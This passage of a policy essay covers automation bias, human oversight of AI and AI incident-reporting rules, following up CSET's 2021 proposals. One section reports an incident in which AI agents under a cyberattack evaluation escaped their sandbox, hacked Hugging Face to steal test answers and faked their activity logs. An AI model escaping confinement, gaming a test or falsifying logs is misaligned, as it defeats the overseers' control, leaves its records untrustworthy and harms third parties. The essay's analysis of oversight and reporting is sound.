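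NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the remedy worked. By late January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether drivers watch the road. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that in March 2026 NHTSA advanced a separate investigation of Tesla's more ambitious Full Self-Driving system. That investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and has reached the stage that typically comes before a possible recall.

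### No time, or no way, to step in

Hoffmann reports that NHTSA found many crashes in which Autopilot returned control less than one second before impact, leaving the driver almost no chance to prevent the crash. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 28 metres in a second. A driver who had been watching the road might have braked before the handover, but a design that depends on drivers watching does not protect them when their attention lapses, and it encourages such lapses.

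In Arnold and Toner's scenario "Autopilot fights back", the pilots react, but the plane's stabilization feature weakens their commands. The scenario is based on the Boeing 737 MAX, which used no machine learning. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators traced both crashes to complications with MCAS, software that Boeing had added to keep the plane stable and prevent stalls.

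Unlike the fictional pilots, who know what they want to do but are blocked by the plane, the real pilots could intervene but had too little information about MCAS. Kahn and colleagues write that pilots could override the system, but that Boeing had not explained the change to them well. American accident investigators found that the pilots' responses did not match what Boeing had assumed when it assessed the hazard.

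The fictional feature is closer to Airbus's design philosophy than to Boeing's. Airbus sets hard limits that stop pilots from making manoeuvres that could damage the plane or cause a loss of control. Boeing traditionally warns pilots at such limits but lets them continue. Both approaches have good safety records, so limiting a pilot's authority isn't necessarily a mistake. It becomes dangerous when the computer is wrong about the situation, or when pilots don't know what it will do.

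Rules and incentives can also take away an operator's power to intervene. Hoffmann describes NarxCare, a program that gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of opioid misuse. Its maker says the score should only inform decisions, but many states require doctors to consult the program before prescribing controlled substances, and in some states police can see its data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences so follow the scores closely, and some patients in real pain struggle to get medication.

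Arnold and Toner also allow for an AI system that itself resists control.

### Checking the pattern as well as each case

An operator with plenty of time and full authority can still miss a failure by checking the wrong thing. Hoffmann describes how ETS, which ran an English test for people seeking British visas, used voice-recognition software to catch people who sat the test for others. If the software flagged a recording, two members of staff had to agree before ETS ruled the result invalid. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of recordings. The reviewers ruled more than half of these invalid and called the rest questionable. The British government used the results to cancel thousands of visas and begin deportations.

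Suppose that 20 of every 100 test-takers cheated and that the software caught them all. It flagged 97, so 77 of those were innocent. A flag raised the chance that a person had cheated only from 20% to 20.6% (20/97), so it provided almost no information. The reviewers found more than half of the 97 results invalid, which is at least 49. Even if those included all 20 cheats, at least 29 would have belonged to innocent people.

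Most of the flags could be correct only if nearly half of all test-takers had cheated. The real rate of cheating is unknown, so the high flag rate doesn't prove by itself that the software was wrong. But it gave anyone who saw it good reason to stop and test the software on recordings from people whose identity was certain.

Hoffmann thinks automation bias probably influenced the reviewers, as did anchoring bias, the tendency to stay close to a number or judgement one has already seen. That is plausible, but even a careful reviewer could have missed the main problem, because no single pair of recordings can show a 97% flag rate. ETS needed someone to look at the totals, since nobody had a fair chance of discovering the fault without them. Seeing the overall pattern isn't always enough, since Routr's dispatchers could see it and let it continue.

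A second reviewer is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because both reviewers may make the same mistakes. If each wrongly accepts 30% of false flags and they judge independently, both will accept only 9%. If the same flags sway them both, the figure could be close to 30%. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, describes a flight-simulator study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

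### What reduces over-trust

One study in Goddard's review found that people relied on a system more appropriately when they knew how it reasoned, but Hoffmann cites cases in which explanations made biases worse. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) investigated why this might happen in four experiments with 3,800 people.

In one study, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, the easiest kind to understand. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people also saw the model's inputs and coefficients. People who saw the workings of a two-input model were better at guessing its predictions. But in the first experiment, people who saw the workings were less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

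The later experiments suggest that the extra detail distracted participants. When they made their own estimate before seeing the model, those shown its workings became better at correcting its mistakes. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the workings essentially disappeared, so a short warning about an unusual case may help more than a full account of the model. The participants were members of the public, not trained operators, but the results are a reason to test explanations on their intended users.

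Teaching people about AI has mixed results too. Hoffmann reports that people who know less about AI rely on its recommendations more, while those who know more can distrust it so much that their decisions become less accurate. Teaching people specifically about automation bias may work better. In the flight-simulator study, participants who learned about this bias and were encouraged to verify the system's output did better than the control group, but Goddard's review also cites research that found no effect from training.

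Two studies in the review found that making people accountable for their decisions increased their vigilance. In a third, outside pressure made no difference, but people who felt accountable made fewer errors. Accountability can also make people less willing to overrule a system. For example, a doctor who expects to be punished for overruling a NarxCare score has a strong reason to defer to it.

Some evidence also supports changing the display. People relied on a system more appropriately when it showed an updated confidence level with each piece of advice instead of one fixed figure. They also seemed less prone to automation bias when a display described the situation rather than telling them what to do. The evidence for each change comes from only one or two studies, often in aviation, so it may not apply in a hospital or a dispatch centre.

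An organisation can test whether its operators notice failures by giving them some wrong outputs in a drill and counting how many they catch, much as researchers have done in experiments. New York's hospitals could have tested Routr's dispatchers this way in November by simulating a night on which the program sent every ambulance to Queens.

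## CSET's policy proposals and what became of them

Arnold and Toner ended their brief with four proposals for the American federal government: share information about AI accidents and near misses, fund safety research, develop standards and testing, and work with other countries. They expected better technology and customer pressure to help but not to be enough. More than five years later, each proposal has partly come about, though states, companies and foreign governments have done much of the work.

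### Learning from accidents and near misses

The first proposal was a national repository of AI accident reports. One model Arnold and Toner offered was the aviation database of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents. The other was the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which companies and the government exchange intelligence on cyberattacks. To get companies to contribute, the government could keep commercial details confidential, set common standards for reports, or make some reports compulsory.

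Near misses matter especially for assurance, because in many of them a person caught the fault. Suppose a repository holds ten accidents in which dispatchers let a misrouting continue. Hospitals can't tell from that number alone how reliable dispatchers are. If dispatchers noticed and corrected 90 other misroutings, they catch 90%, and hospitals might study what was different about the ten they missed. If they corrected only ten others, they catch half, and the hospitals need another safeguard.

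In 2024 CSET developed the idea into a plan in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. The plan combined mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports on incidents outside the mandate, and reports from the public, including journalists and watchdog groups. Each type of reporting has limits when used alone. Voluntary reporting in healthcare, for example, had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. The plan also called for an independent agency to investigate the causes of significant incidents.

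In a CSET follow-up, *AI Incidents* (January 2025), Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase proposed that mandatory reports include the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances of the incident. Those circumstances could include what operators saw and did. Dixon and Frase again recommended an investigative agency, because some facts may not be apparent when a company files its report. An operator's reasons are often among those facts. In the Routr scenario, they emerge only when state investigators interview a dispatcher months later.

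Aviation investigators have a more detailed scheme for this, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites the scheme, which covers unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, poor supervision and the influence of the organisation. An investigator who applied it to Routr would record that the dispatchers did nothing, then ask who trained them and whether anyone had told them when to overrule the program.

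### What the law makes companies report

Only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026). New York and Illinois have since adopted their own, which take effect in 2027.

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier" models, which take enormous computing power to train. Their developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

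Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. The definition leaves out most near misses. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, at least a bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

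An incident in the summer of 2026 tested these limits. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was measuring how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. Its researchers had turned off some safeguards and confined the agents to an environment with no internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 700 agents joined the attack, and agents faked parts of their activity logs. This was an assurance failure in CSET's sense because OpenAI lost control of systems it was running. The false logs also made the agents harder to monitor.

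A California official told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned of it because Hugging Face and then OpenAI chose to disclose it. If the law had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the date, why the incident qualified, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list what else officials would need to know, including how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took, and whether earlier incidents should have alerted the company.

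OpenAI let two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Their inquiry covered June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. As a result, the public knows much more about what the agents did than about what their supervisors noticed.

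In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, quotes the accusation that OpenAI made agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users. More information may come out through the lawsuit, because a court can order a company to hand over records that SB 53 does not require it to submit.

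European rules call for more detail. The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. Developers can show they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, signatories must describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause. They must file a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

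Article 73 of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include software for dispatching emergency services. It is the only one of these rules that would clearly apply to a specialised program like Routr.

| Rule | Who must report, and when | Would it cover Routr? | What the report would reveal about operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, within 15 days | Probably not | Little beyond a short description |
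| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers, within 72 hours | Probably not | Little beyond a short description |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories, within 2 to 15 days | Probably not | Possibly a lot, through the root cause |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk systems, within 10 days of learning of a death | Yes | Whatever the maker's investigation finds |

Under the EU rules, the hospitals would have to tell Routr's maker about the deaths and keep the program's logs for at least six months. The logs might show that nobody overrode the program that night, but not why. These duties were to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for systems like Routr to as late as December 2027.

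Other organisations may learn little from the American reports. New York's are exempt from the state's public-records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and California's are exempt from California's. California will publish anonymised totals instead, with the first set due on January 1, 2027.

Congress has not created the national repository that CSET wanted. In 2024 Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis proposed a voluntary database of AI security and safety incidents, but their bill did not become law. In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, held a workshop on managing AI incidents. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a slide deck for the workshop, explains that AI failures are hard to document because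 they depend so much on where and how people use the system.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, comes closest to the cybersecurity centres that Arnold and Toner had in mind. Its members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but none of these categories is about operators who miss a fault.

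### Money for safety research

The second proposal was for the federal government to fund research on robustness, specification and assurance. Assurance research could produce better ways to interpret a model and better displays for the people monitoring it. Arnold and Toner wrote that the government and industry spent billions of dollars a year on AI research, but almost none of it on safety. They welcomed the 2021 defense authorization act, which called on the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy to invest in "trustworthy AI", but did not know how much funding would result.

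The act authorised about $4.8 billion for AI research at the NSF over five years and $1.15 billion at the Department of Energy. Congress still had to appropriate the money, and most of it was for AI in general. The sums that clearly went to safety were much smaller. In 2023 the NSF awarded $10.9 million for research on safe learning systems, in a programme it ran with two philanthropic funders. That year the NSF and NIST also announced $20 million for an institute on trustworthy AI led by the University of Maryland.

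Together these awards equal about 0.6% of what the act authorised for the NSF. Safety research's true share is higher, because other grants also support some of it. But the awards are not evidence of the large shift in spending that Arnold and Toner wanted, and only part of the money was for helping people oversee AI.

### Standards, testing and outside evaluators

In 2021 there was no accepted definition of safe AI and no standard way to test a system for accident risk. CSET's third proposal was for federal agencies to develop both. Congress would pay for a National AI Testbed at NIST, a digital platform where anyone could stress-test a system using standard datasets, code and test environments.

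NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, as the 2021 act required. It is a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing risks, and it deals with operators more directly than CSET's proposals did. Organisations that follow it should define and document how people will oversee a system and how proficient its operators need to be. But it sets no minimum standard, so an organisation could document its oversight process thoroughly without finding out whether its operators notice faults.

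NIST has also built some testing tools, including Dioptra, a program for checking how well models withstand attacks. But no national testbed on the scale CSET proposed appears to exist, and one would need more than data and code to test oversight. Testers can use a dataset to measure how often Routr misroutes calls, but to learn whether anyone would intervene, they need dispatchers, the real display and a fault for the dispatchers to catch.

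NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department gave it its current name and role. CAISI focuses on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its tests show what a model can do, which helps people decide how closely to oversee it, but they don't show whether people can oversee it effectively.

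AI companies have recently let outside evaluators do more of this work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

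OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with the AI evaluators METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each also works within an agreed scope, which may matter more than the redactions, since the scope agreed for the Hugging Face inquiry excluded the company's own safeguards.

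Evaluators inside a company can ask who saw an alert and what they did about it, which an outside testbed could never reveal. But they can work there only with the company's consent. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits of leading AI companies, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, does not require such audits.

### Work across borders

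The fourth proposal was for the United States to work on AI safety with its allies, through joint research, standards bodies and organisations such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). This could help with oversight because the same model may run in many countries, so operators who notice a fault in one country could warn operators elsewhere.

Several of these forums have taken up the subject. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) noted that the OECD had convened an expert group on incident reporting, and the OECD published a common framework for reports in 2025. The International Organization for Standardization has issued a standard for how organisations manage AI. In November 2024 the United States, Britain and others also launched a network of government AI safety institutes.

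Sharing the contents of reports is harder. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act lets European authorities exchange confidential information with other countries once they agree how to protect it. But some US state laws restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of their internally used models, even though federal agencies may be best placed to act on that information.

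Arnold and Toner also hoped that accident prevention could be a way to engage with China. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is an important principle of oversight, but they didn't say how to make human control effective. The operators who approved Patriot's mistaken attacks had formal control too. China's reporting rules for generative AI focus on illegal content, so they would rarely reveal a failure of oversight.

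### The missing proposal for operators

Arnold and Toner blame accidents partly on poor interfaces, untrained users and too much trust in AI systems. None of their four proposals deals directly with the people who operate those systems. The proposed research and standards could cover operators, and accident reports could show where they struggle, but none of the proposals requires anyone to train operators or fix confusing displays.

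In CSET's 2024 study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues make three recommendations. The first is to set qualification standards for users, and they suggest that organisations and governments may need to make people requalify when a system changes. Drivers, for example, often receive new automated features through a software update that comes with written notes but no exam. The second is that designers keep a system's behaviour consistent and explain any departure to existing users, which might have helped the 737 MAX pilots. The third is that organisations regularly review whether their policies still suit what a system can do.

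These are only recommendations, but Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. Makers must design a system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

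The wording is close to CSET's definition of assurance, and together the two articles address most of what went wrong with Routr. But a system can formally meet every condition while its operators still defer to it. Routr's dispatchers could apparently override it already. Telling them about automation bias might have helped, but the evidence on such training is mixed.

Article 14 also has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The British visa cases show that such a safeguard can be weak.

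A more demanding rule would require organisations to test their operators in drills. Kahn and colleagues' qualification standards could include such a test, or a regulator could interpret "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring one.

### Objections to mandates

Some of the objections to mandatory reporting are practical. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from the May workshop that present the Frontier Model Forum's work, lists several pitfalls. Short deadlines may not leave time for thorough analysis, and a duty to report is no substitute for the ability to respond. Companies may also share less with each other if sharing could accidentally trigger a legal obligation.

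Arnold and Llerena propose solving the problem of deadlines by letting companies send a brief notice first and a full account once they have dealt with the emergency. The EU's Code of Practice already works roughly this way. The approach suits oversight failures in particular, because interviewing operators takes time.

Fear of punishment is harder to deal with. Wei and Heim warn that people may not volunteer information to an agency that could fine them for what they report. They found that few reporting systems both teach safety lessons and hold companies to account. Aviation separates the two by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run a voluntary system that keeps reporters anonymous and gives them some protection from liability.

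AI has no real confidential reporting channel for operators. New York can fine a developer that breaks its reporting law, so the developer has a reason to file, but a dispatcher who ignored an alarm still has reason to keep quiet. Mandatory company reports would therefore work better alongside such a channel.

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, supports mandatory transparency but is wary of detailed rules. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. California took this approach in SB 53, which requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk but doesn't prescribe how they manage it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the aim as producing evidence for later policy, but add that the state must make sure it receives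 enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI now wants a stronger law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

Bailey's concern is persuasive for rules about how to build or test a model, which a new technique could make obsolete within a year. It is less persuasive for rules about operators, because people had trouble monitoring reliable machines long before modern AI. A requirement to test whether dispatchers notice a fault would still make sense after the hospitals replaced Routr with a better system.
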